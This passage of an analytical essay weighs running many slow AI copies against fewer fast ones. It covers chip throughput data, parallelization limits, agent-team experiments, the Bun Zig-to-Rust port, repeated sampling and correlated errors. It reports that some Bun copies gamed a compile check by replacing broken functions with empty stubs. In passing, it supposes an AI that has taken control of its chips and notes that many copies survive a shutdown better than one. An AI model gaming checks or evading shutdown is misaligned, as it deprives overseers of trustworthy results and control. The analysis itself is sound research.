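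The fast arrangement has a bigger problem, which is the delay when chips exchange data. At 1,350 tokens a second, each token takes 0.74 milliseconds, all of it spent reading the weights and caches. By Erdil's count, the model's 250 layers would also require 1,000 exchanges between chips for each token. He puts the fixed delay per exchange at 6.8 microseconds on H100s, so these delays alone would take 6.8 milliseconds per token and limit the copy to about 147 tokens a second. Epoch AI fitted its own model to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds a step. Dean says that the example assumes fast enough connections between the chips, and he was relatively confident that communication would not change the overall curve much. The evidence from existing chips suggests he is wrong about the fast end, unless new hardware can remove most of the delay.

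His forecast has the company choose an arrangement between the two extremes. For early 2027, it assumes that 4,000 of the chips run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. The slow arrangement would run 1.76 million copies on the same chips. On these assumptions, the company gets about a sixth as many copies, each about five times as fast, and loses only 13 percent of throughput. This arrangement is also far less exposed to the communication problem.

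### What tests on real chips show

Tests on current hardware also show that slow agents can be sped up with little loss of total output. AA-AgentPerf, the benchmark of simultaneous coding agents mentioned earlier, replays recorded sessions of up to 200 turns and searches for the largest number of agents a system can run while meeting its targets. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the speed targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro at launch as 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports 91,507 agents per megawatt on GB300 chips at 20 tokens a second. NVIDIA reports 61,400 at 30 tokens a second. Agents at the higher speed are 50% faster, but there are about a third fewer of them, so total output hardly changes.

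The first of those figures comes from a news site, and the two may come from different test runs. But SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* shows the same pattern for the same model. Throughput stayed near 10,000 tokens a second per GB300 chip as each user's speed rose from 13 to 18 tokens a second. At higher speeds, throughput fell.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, runs an open benchmark called InferenceX that covers higher speeds. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes one configuration in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists results for Kimi K3 on Nvidia's B300 at several speeds, and SemiAnalysis gives two results for GLM 5.3 on the GB300. Dividing throughput by speed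 shows how the number of copies changes, as long as the mix of input and output stays the same.

| Case | Tokens a second per copy | Speed rises | Copies fall | Throughput falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's imagined chips | 45 to 1,350 | 30-fold | 440-fold | 15-fold |
| Shan and colleagues' example | 25 to 260 | 10-fold | 300-fold | 30-fold |
| Kimi K3 on B300 | 50 to 200 | 4-fold | 12-fold | 3-fold |
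| GLM 5.3 on GB300 | 177 to 224 | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold |

In the second row, a tenfold gain in speed requires giving up nearly as many copies as AI 2027's 30-fold gain. The last row covers a narrow range at high speed, where a 27 percent gain in speed means running less than half as many copies.

Real curves are also uneven. Kimi K3's throughput halved as speed rose from 100 to 150 tokens a second, then fell by only 2 percent from 150 to 200. This happens because operators have only certain ways to divide the work, some of which suit a given model and chip well.

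Erdil discusses an idealised machine with no communication delays. Spreading each model over eight times as many chips would make it four times as fast but halve throughput, and an operator could repeat the step indefinitely. Each fourfold speedup would reduce the number of copies by seven eighths. For Kimi K3, the same speedup reduced the number by eleven twelfths, so over that range a real system did only moderately worse than the ideal.

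### From a price premium to a number of copies

Several developers sell a "fast mode", which generates answers more quickly at a higher price per token. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, compare ordinary service to a city bus and fast service to a racing car that carries one or two people. According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a fast mode needs no special hardware. The provider runs smaller batches on the same chips, so each token must cover a larger share of the chips' cost.

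A premium per token understates what a fast copy costs, because the copy also uses more tokens an hour. The two ratios have to be multiplied:

ordinary copies given up per fast copy = price ratio per token × speed ratio

If a fast mode were twice as fast and cost three times as much per token, an hour of one fast copy would cost as much as an hour of six ordinary ones. The same calculation can be done with estimated computing costs from the InferenceX results instead of retail prices. Kimi K3 costs about $0.10 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second and $0.31 at 200. The fast copy therefore costs 3.1 times as much per token and produces four times as many tokens an hour, so it costs as much to run as about 12 ordinary copies. This agrees with the table because both calculations use the same measured throughput.

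The same chips can also run more copies at a lower speed. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test on Nvidia's A800 in which the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. If the hourly cost of the hardware was fixed, total output rose by the same factor of 2.6, so six times as many copies each ran at a little under half their former speed.

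Retail prices are a less reliable guide. Shan and colleagues think fast modes may earn higher profit margins. If so, the premium overstates how many ordinary copies the chips could have run instead. Demand affects the price too. Erdil could match the speeds that providers offered in 2024 only by assuming customers valued each token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, so a token delivered twice as fast was worth about eight times as much. Customers waiting at a screen may have reasons to pay for speed that would not apply to copies working on their own.

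### What sets the top speed

If memory bandwidth were the only limit, current chips could run models much faster than they do. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips reads 64 TB a second, and GLM-5 at 8-bit precision has to read about 42 GB for each token, which would allow about 1,500 tokens a second. Ordinary serving software reached 136 tokens a second in the best 8-bit test, partly because it loses time starting thousands of small programs one after another. Shan and colleagues tested TileRT, which combines these programs into one that stays running on the chips. It reached 494 tokens a second with short prompts and 340 with prompts of 8,000 tokens.

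That is about 60 times the pace of human thought at its best, using the earlier conversion of 380 words a minute. But TileRT uses the whole eight-chip server to run one copy at a time. Adapting it to each new type of model also takes considerable engineering, because the program has to set in advance how the chips will divide the work.

Producing several tokens at each step also saves time. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token. If the large model accepts each drafted token with 80 percent probability, even an endless draft would yield only about five tokens per pass. In practice, Erdil finds that the method can roughly double the speed at a given cost.

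Smaller models also run faster, but may be less capable. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, for models that use all their weights for every token, so a model a quarter of the size runs about twice as fast. The rule fits speeds that providers using Nvidia chips achieved in 2024, from about 400 tokens a second with 8 billion weights to about 56 with 405 billion. For AI 2027's 10 trillion weights, the rule gives about 11 tokens a second on the same hardware, though this extends it far beyond the data.

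Better chips have raised the top speed slowly. Erdil's model puts the maximum for Llama 3 70B at 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100. The number of copies per chip has grown much faster in more recent generations. At 30 tokens a second, Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300, against 1.4 on the older H200. Fast copies may soon need less power too. Nvidia claims that its new Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens a second for each user, although SemiAnalysis has yet to review the company's measurement.

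Some companies avoid the slow trip to separate memory by storing the weights on the processor chip itself. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of on-chip memory and about 330 times the memory bandwidth of the eight-chip B200 server. Such chips hold the speed records for models that fit on them, but their memory is too small for large models. Kimi K2.6 would need at least 12 wafers to store its weights. At the $2 to $3 million per wafer that Dean assumes, those 12 would cost $24 to $36 million, not counting the memory each copy needs for its cache.

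Higher memory bandwidth doesn't bring a proportional gain in speed. The chipmaker Groq's processors read their memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100, yet Erdil found that the fastest service using them was generally only two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia chips. Each Groq chip holds about 0.23 GB, so running a large model requires passing results through hundreds of them.

Shan and colleagues point out that ordinary chips have another advantage: an operator can use software to switch them between large, slow batches and small, fast ones from hour to hour, while changing a fleet of specialised chips takes months. Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast versions of their models by running TileRT on part of their existing hardware. A developer, or an AI that had taken control of its chips, could run many slow copies in the morning and far fewer fast ones on the same chips in the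 afternoon.

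## What more copies add, and where they stop adding

A developer running many copies can divide one job among them, have them all work on the same problem, or combine their judgements on a question. How much an extra copy adds depends on which of these the developer does.

### The parallel exponent

For work that a team divides up, economists usually assume that

pace of progress = constant × N^λ

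where N is the number of workers and λ (lambda) is the parallel exponent. If λ is 1, twice as many workers make progress twice as fast. The earlier square-root example had a λ of 0.5, so a hundred times as many workers raised the pace only tenfold.

Forecasters of AI progress have used values from about 0.4 to about 0.7. The lower value seems to come from studies of human software projects, and it may not apply to AI copies.

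| Increase in workers | Increase in pace, λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.2-fold | 5-fold |
| 100-fold | 6.3-fold | 10-fold | 25-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 40-fold | 100-fold | 630-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 250-fold | 1,000-fold | 16,000-fold |

The choice of λ matters little when a team doubles in size, because the pace rises 1.3-fold at 0.4 and 1.6-fold at 0.7. When the team grows from a few hundred researchers to Karnofsky's several hundred million copies, the pace is about 60 times higher at 0.7 than at 0.4. No research field has ever grown a millionfold, so the bottom row is a long extrapolation.

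The exponent also matters to arguments that AI research could speed itself up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats AI labour as compute times efficiency, C × A, so algorithms that are twice as efficient provide twice as much labour on the same chips. That labour then goes into finding the next improvement:

rate of increase of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is a constant, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. With compute fixed, growth keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β. If β is 0.6, for example, a λ of 0.7 would produce an explosion but a λ of 0.5 would not. The model leaves out any gain in each copy's intelligence, so the paper presents it as something of a lower bound.

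### Trammell's ceiling

Under the power law, doubling a project's workers multiplies its pace by the same amount however many it already has, so with enough workers it could reach any pace. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. In his example, adding any number of engineers to a factory that makes robots will not double its productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

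Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps workers divide a job, coordinate and combine the results. In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the workers or this technology. If λ is 0.5 and the current technology can make use of at most 10,000 copies, those copies together work 100 times as fast as a single copy. Ten million copies would also work only 100 times as fast, instead of the 3,160 times that the power law alone would give.

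Better tools would raise this ceiling, so the effect of automating research depends on how quickly the tools improve. Trammell considers three cases:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of effective researchers grows, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual forecasts stand.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology as a whole, progress explodes more slowly.
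- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

He gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. In a training run, each adjustment to a model's weights starts from the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes faster chips or some other technical advance. The second is that researchers need to coordinate their thinking. A million researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't repeat one another, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

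Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the kind of model that Trammell criticises. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. Efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, and in the model this means that automated research would keep accelerating. The report acknowledges that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, but expects that better algorithms could make experiments faster and reduce the compute they need. Trammell agrees that comparing the past growth of efficiency and effort is informative. If efficiency had grown more slowly than effort, his model too would rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. Since efficiency seems to have grown faster, he thinks the outcome also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves.

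In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more confident of an explosion. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity (growth without limit) within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. But Trammell's ceiling would remain even after AI had taken over every task, so fast automation doesn't fully answer him.

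Trammell doesn't estimate how high the ceiling is. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to use them, and that hardly anyone has studied the question for AI. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. The period needs to be fixed because historical data mix the effect of crowding among people working at the same time with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas over the years.

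His underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a second approach, looking back at how people have already improved NanoGPT's training. Researchers could have found the improvements all at once if they work separately, but probably had to find them in order if each is useful only when combined with earlier ones.

A ceiling of this kind limits only one line of work. Copies that a chip-design project cannot use could still trade shares, write software or look for security flaws. Ten million copies spread over a thousand unrelated projects might all be useful, even if no project could use more than 10,000.

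People set a separate limit for as long as they do part of the research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the most that unlimited AI labour could achieve:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, even infinitely many copies raise research capacity only a hundredfold. As σ approaches zero, the maximum falls to tenfold, the limit given by Amdahl's law. If AI could do 99 percent of the tasks and σ were still 0.5, the maximum would be ten-thousandfold.

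### Experiments with teams of agents

Nobody has published an experiment on the scale Trammell has in mind, but researchers have tested small teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. In some teams, the members worked independently, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In others, they debated among themselves, took direction from a coordinating agent, or did both. Every arrangement had the same limit on total steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

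| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −2% | −15% |
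| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent. The average change across all the benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent, but individual results ranged from very large losses to very large gains.

The financial questions split easily into separate parts. One agent could read news about regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these in turn and ran out of steps before covering them all in depth. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third had anything necessary to do.

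Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This rule is loose, because the statistical model behind it predicts only about 37 percent of the variation in results and there are exceptions. On WorkBench, agents that debated did slightly better than a single agent, even though the single agent already succeeded 63 percent of the time.

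The study tested whether to split a fixed number of steps among several agents, so citing it as evidence that more agents don't help, as some do, goes too far. In the headcount framing, extra copies come with extra chips, so a team of four could take four times as many steps as one agent. The study does measure coordination overhead well, and that overhead was high. Teams used between 58 and 515 percent more tokens than single agents, and on tasks with a strict order, the overhead outweighed any benefit in teams of no more than four. These results can't show what happens with thousands of agents.

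*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied somewhat larger teams of agents building web applications. The title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The number of tokens each agent used fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams. A team of twenty might still have produced better software than a team of eight, or finished sooner, because token use doesn't measure quality or speed.

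### The Bun port

A much larger team succeeded in May 2026, on a job that was unusually easy to divide and check. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used copies of Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 automated workflows that ran over 11 days, with about 64 copies working at the peak. The new version passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

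The first attempt to run all the copies together failed within minutes. They were sharing one set of files, and one copy ran a command that put aside everyone's unsaved changes. Another copy brought changes back, and then a further command discarded them. Sumner had the workflow forbid these commands and divided the copies among four separate sets of files, 16 to each. Within a set, the copies worked in groups of four, with one writing, two looking for faults and one applying the corrections. The finished code had about 16,000 compile errors, so the workflow sorted them by the part of the program they were in and divided them among the copies.

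Few projects are this easy to divide. The old code showed what each of the 1,448 new files had to do, so the copies could write most of them at the same time. They then used the compiler and a test suite with more than a million checks to find their mistakes. Some of the work still had to wait. The copies wrote most of the code in the first days, but getting it to pass the tests on every platform took roughly the second half of the project.

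Sumner's figures also allow a rough comparison between copies and engineers. Sixty-four copies running day and night for 11 days would have worked about 17,000 hours. Three engineers would work about 6,000 hours in the year he estimates they would need. If that estimate is right, each copy did on average at least a third as much per hour as an engineer, even though half of the copies were reviewing. The port could have been this fast without any copy being quicker or better than a person, because there were many copies and they didn't stop.

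Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and nobody can check his estimate of how long engineers would have taken. There is some outside evidence that the translated code works. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the version number of a then-unreleased version of Bun in his own installation of Anthropic's Claude Code, which fits Sumner's claim that Claude Code runs on the Rust version. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and changing their instructions when something went wrong, so the copies did not manage the project on their own.

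### Why copies may coordinate better than people

Values of λ from human teams may be too low for AI. A new employee can take months to become useful, and takes up colleagues' time while learning. A new copy has the same weights as existing copies and can start with the same context. For Bun, Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide that every later copy could follow from the start.

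Trammell agrees that these advantages are real. He expects that moving from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. He adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies, and that in some economic models this would speed up progress a great deal. But even after that jump, there would be a limit on how many can usefully work together, and a growing population of copies could eventually reach it.

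Even with a shared guide, the Bun copies at first undid one another's work. Better tools for sharing information could help. If copies could share their internal states without putting them into words, much of the coordination problem might disappear, but experiments would still take just as long.

### Repeated attempts

Copies hardly need to coordinate if they all try the same problem and one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

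1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has probability p of succeeding, a 90 percent chance of at least one success takes about 2.3/p attempts. That is 230 attempts if p is 1 percent, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. If p is zero, more attempts don't raise the chance of success.

Brown and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a coding model of the time, try to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 percent, which means that many attempts by a weaker model beat one attempt by a stronger system. Newer models have since overtaken all of these scores.

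The result also shows that repeated attempts help with some bugs more than others. If every bug had a 15.9 percent chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them, but 44 percent remained. A bug with even a 1 percent chance would remain unfixed after 250 attempts only about 8 percent of the time. So most of the remaining bugs must have had a chance below 1 percent per attempt, and some may have had no chance at all.

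*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) showed that this unevenness explains why scores on whole benchmarks rise so slowly. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. But a benchmark contains many problems that each attempt has only a tiny chance of solving, and once the easier ones are solved, the average depends mostly on these. Each tenfold increase in copies therefore lets the model solve another group of hard problems, until the only ones left are those it has no chance of solving.

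All of this assumes somebody can tell which attempts succeeded. Brown and colleagues could run tests to see which fixes worked. Where they had no test, they took the most common answer or had another model score the answers, and the gains levelled off after several hundred attempts.

An imperfect check limits the value of repeated attempts, no matter how many there are. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and a check accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the check accepts 100 right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9 percent chance of being right. Ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many accepted answers, but the chance that any one of them is right would still be 9 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, the check would have to accept no more than about one in 9,000 wrong answers.

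*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this problem in real programming tests. Weaker models more often wrote code that passed the tests but was wrong, so no number of attempts could match the accuracy of a single attempt by a strong enough model. Similarly, when Sumner asked for code that compiled in the Bun project, some copies replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He had to tell the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

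Extra attempts can even lower the success rate when nothing checks them. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams whose members worked independently, with no step to choose between their outputs, succeeded on 37 percent of tasks on average, compared with 47 percent for single agents, although each team member also had fewer steps to work with.

The value of repeated attempts therefore depends on the goal. A computer can check a formal proof almost perfectly, and an attempt to break into a server clearly succeeds or fails. But it may take years to find out which of a million proposals for a business strategy or a research programme was any good.

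### Pooling judgements

When no quick check exists, a large group of copies could combine their opinions instead. If many people estimate a quantity independently, their errors tend to cancel out, and the average is better than most individual estimates. Copies of one model are not independent, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

The correlation between two copies' errors, ρ (rho), is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If one copy's estimates have variance v, the average of N copies has variance v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. For n independent copies it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, which is how many independent judges the group is worth:

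effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent judges, a hundred are worth about nine, and a million are worth about ten. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so a million copies are worth about 100 judges if ρ is 0.01 and only two if it is 0.5.

If each copy's forecast of a project's cost is typically wrong by $20 million, the average of a million independent forecasts would be wrong by about $20,000. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the average would be wrong by about $6.3 million, and adding another million copies would hardly improve it.

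Voting has a similar problem. If a question has two possible answers and each copy has a 40 percent chance of choosing the right one, a large vote will almost certainly give the wrong answer, and adding copies makes that more likely.

Even different models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If two models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

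The 60 percent figure can't be used as ρ in the formula, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong, while ρ also depends on how often only one model is wrong. But copies of a single model have more in common than models from different companies, so their errors are probably more alike. Kim and colleagues' redundancy score of 0.41 to 0.50 for their teams doesn't give ρ either. It measures how similar the agents' outputs were, and outputs can be similar because they are all correct.

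Trammell thinks the similarity of today's copies is a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects the problem to shrink, because developers can change an AI model far more easily than a person can change their own mind. If developers trained each copy further, a team of AI systems could eventually think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size.

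Giving copies different instructions already helps to some extent. The reviewers in the Bun project were copies of the same model as the writers, but they saw only the changes to the code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught faults that the writer and the compiler had both missed, including one that would have released the same memory twice, so their errors did not fully match the writer's.

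The effective number applies only to judgements that the copies pool. A million copies can still translate a million different contracts, however correlated their errors are. But if the model misunderstands a legal term, the same mistake may appear in every contract that uses it.

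## What faster thinking adds, and where the world sets the pace

A copy that runs a hundred times faster can do the work of a hundred ordinary copies by taking their tasks in turn. If it spends a hundredth of every hour on each task, each task gets as much thinking as an ordinary copy would give it. A hundred ordinary copies can't replace the fast copy in the same way, because adding copies doesn't shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

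At equal throughput, a few fast copies should be worth at least as much as many slow ones. On real chips throughput is rarely equal, because running copies much faster usually lowers the total. Even when throughput is equal, a hundred slow copies are better than one fast copy for some jobs.

Some jobs require being in many places at once. One fast copy can handle a hundred phone calls by switching between them, because people talk slowly. But it can't work inside a hundred computer networks that have no connection to one another, or steer a hundred drones that have lost their radio link, because each network or drone needs its own local copy.

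The need to keep separate contexts is a second exception. A hundred projects with 100,000 tokens of notes each come to 10 million tokens, more than most current models can take in at once. The fast copy would have to save its notes on one project and load those for another each time it switched. Switching would take time and memory, but it wouldn't make the work impossible.

A group can also survive losses. Someone who finds the fast copy and switches it off stops all hundred tasks, but if they switch off 99 of the slow copies, one is still running. Backups narrow this difference if something still running can restart them.

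### Problems that need many steps in order

How much speed is worth beyond this depends on how many problems consist of long chains of steps that depend on earlier ones. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems do, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning. They compare easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in independently, so adding solvers makes it faster. One hard puzzle may take the same total work as many easy ones, but each of its blanks depends on others, so adding solvers doesn't speed it up.

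The formal definition of an inherently serial problem comes from complexity theory, which studies how the resources a problem needs grow with its size. A problem is parallel if a circuit can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's size, while the circuit's width grows no faster than a polynomial in that size. It is inherently serial if no such circuit exists. For an input of a million items, the logarithm is about 20, so a parallel method might need 20 steps, or 400 (20 squared), where an obvious method needs a million.

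Rule 110 is a simple example. It is a row of cells, each on or off, and eight fixed rules determine each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. Nobody knows a general way to find a cell's state a million steps later without working through the steps in between. Colliding billiard balls are similar, because a suitable arrangement of balls and walls can carry out any computation.

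These results depend on an assumption that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved: that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no efficient parallel ones. They also describe the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most of the cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation. Many copies can even replace a long chain of sequential steps by guessing the whole chain and checking all its steps at once, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

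In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) worked out this exchange rate for one task. A model gets a list of links in a network, a starting point and two possible end points, and has to identify which end point is connected to the start. The network has a series of junctions, with a short route and a long one between each junction and the next. The model can't determine from a junction which route is short.

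For their proof, they assumed that a reasoner can look up the neighbours only of points it has already reached. Suppose there are d junctions, and the long route at each is twice the length l of the short one. A chain of slightly more than 2 × l × d lookups will almost always succeed if d is large. A chain of slightly less than 1.5 × l × d lookups, which is a little over a quarter shorter, does hardly better than a coin toss, even though the shortest path takes only l × d. If copies each run one of these shorter chains and take a majority vote, the number of copies needed to be right two thirds of the time grows exponentially with d.

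They then trained small language models on networks of this kind that also had dead ends. A model trained to search and backtrack solved every network. On networks with five junctions, a model trained to write out only the shortest path succeeded 0 percent of the time, because it had to guess at each junction. The chance of guessing the whole path is 1 in 768, so the model would need about 1,800 independent attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A sixth junction would raise that to about 7,100 attempts, while the searching model would need only about ten more steps. In tests with three junctions, the success rate of repeated guesses closely followed this calculation.

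Larger models behaved similarly. Three open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion weights, needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did better than chance, and voting among many chains of reasoning helped little until each chain was that long.

A slow copy can also write a long chain if it has time, so these results favour speed only when there is a deadline. In an hour, a copy running at 50 tokens a second can write 180,000 tokens in a row, and a copy running at 500 can write 1.8 million. If a problem needs a chain of a million tokens, only the fast copy will have an answer within the hour.

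### One long chain or many short ones

A network of junctions is an artificial task, chosen to make serial steps matter. On more ordinary problems, the advantage of long chains is smaller and sometimes disappears.

Several comparisons at equal token counts favour working in sequence. Liu and colleagues cite tests by Aggarwal and Welleck on four mathematics benchmarks, in which one longer chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among shorter ones. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that repeatedly refining an answer beat voting among parallel attempts with the same compute.

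The most detailed comparison uses 456 hard problems from programming competitions. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-weight model to write a program, check it and revise it based on the check. A single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and solved about 34 percent of the problems. With 160,000 tokens, independent attempts solved about 45 percent and successive revisions about 49 percent. Revision levelled off at about 55 percent, after half a million tokens. Running 16 such sequences side by side raised the result to 61 percent and used 7.6 million tokens per problem.

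A lead of four percentage points is much smaller than the exponential gap in the network task. Zhang and colleagues recommend parallel attempts mainly because they finish sooner, but a fast enough copy could finish a series of revisions in the same time and keep the four-point lead.

Other results favour many short attempts. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) had models answer the same question several times. On mathematics benchmarks, the answer with the shortest chain of reasoning was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. The longest chains did worse than random ones. This suggests a way to use extra copies that takes little compute, by starting several at once and taking the answer of whichever finishes first. It doesn't show that cutting a chain short would improve its answer, since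 a chain may be long because the model made a mistake early on.

In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) found advantages both to building on earlier translation attempts and to making separate ones. The best translations were better when attempts built on earlier ones, particularly when there were few attempts. With many attempts, these translations read more naturally but could become less accurate.

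In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five inexpensive models on mathematics, programming and longer computer tasks. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one answer, 48 when it criticised and revised that answer, and 52 when it wrote three answers and picked one. The last two methods had the same spending limit, but writing three answers cost $0.176 per problem and revising cost $0.096, so the compute wasn't equal. On 160 office tasks in simulated apps, the model's successes fell from 78 to 55 when it had to stop every two turns to review its work. Drafting several plans before starting didn't help the five models on average either, partly because two of them often failed to produce a usable plan.

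A single mathematics answer in this study could run to 131,072 tokens, so each of the three answers already contained a long chain of reasoning. Mirtaheri and colleagues also expect that once each chain is long enough, making extra attempts will help more than lengthening the chain. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which one long chain did worse than parallel samples with the same budget once it passed a certain length.

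Extra steps seem to help most when each one brings new information. Zhang and colleagues' model was trained specifically to find faults in programs, and it used what the checks found to make its revisions. A model that only rereads its own answer may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

None of this makes slow copies better than fast ones. A fast copy can make several short attempts in a row, each with a clean context, in the time a group of slow copies would take to make theirs in parallel. The results that favour parallel samples identify work on which speed has no advantage over number, but not work on which it is a disadvantage.

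### Fifty years of research in one

Benchmark problems take minutes or hours. The best-known argument about speed over a whole research programme is a thought experiment. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
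| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
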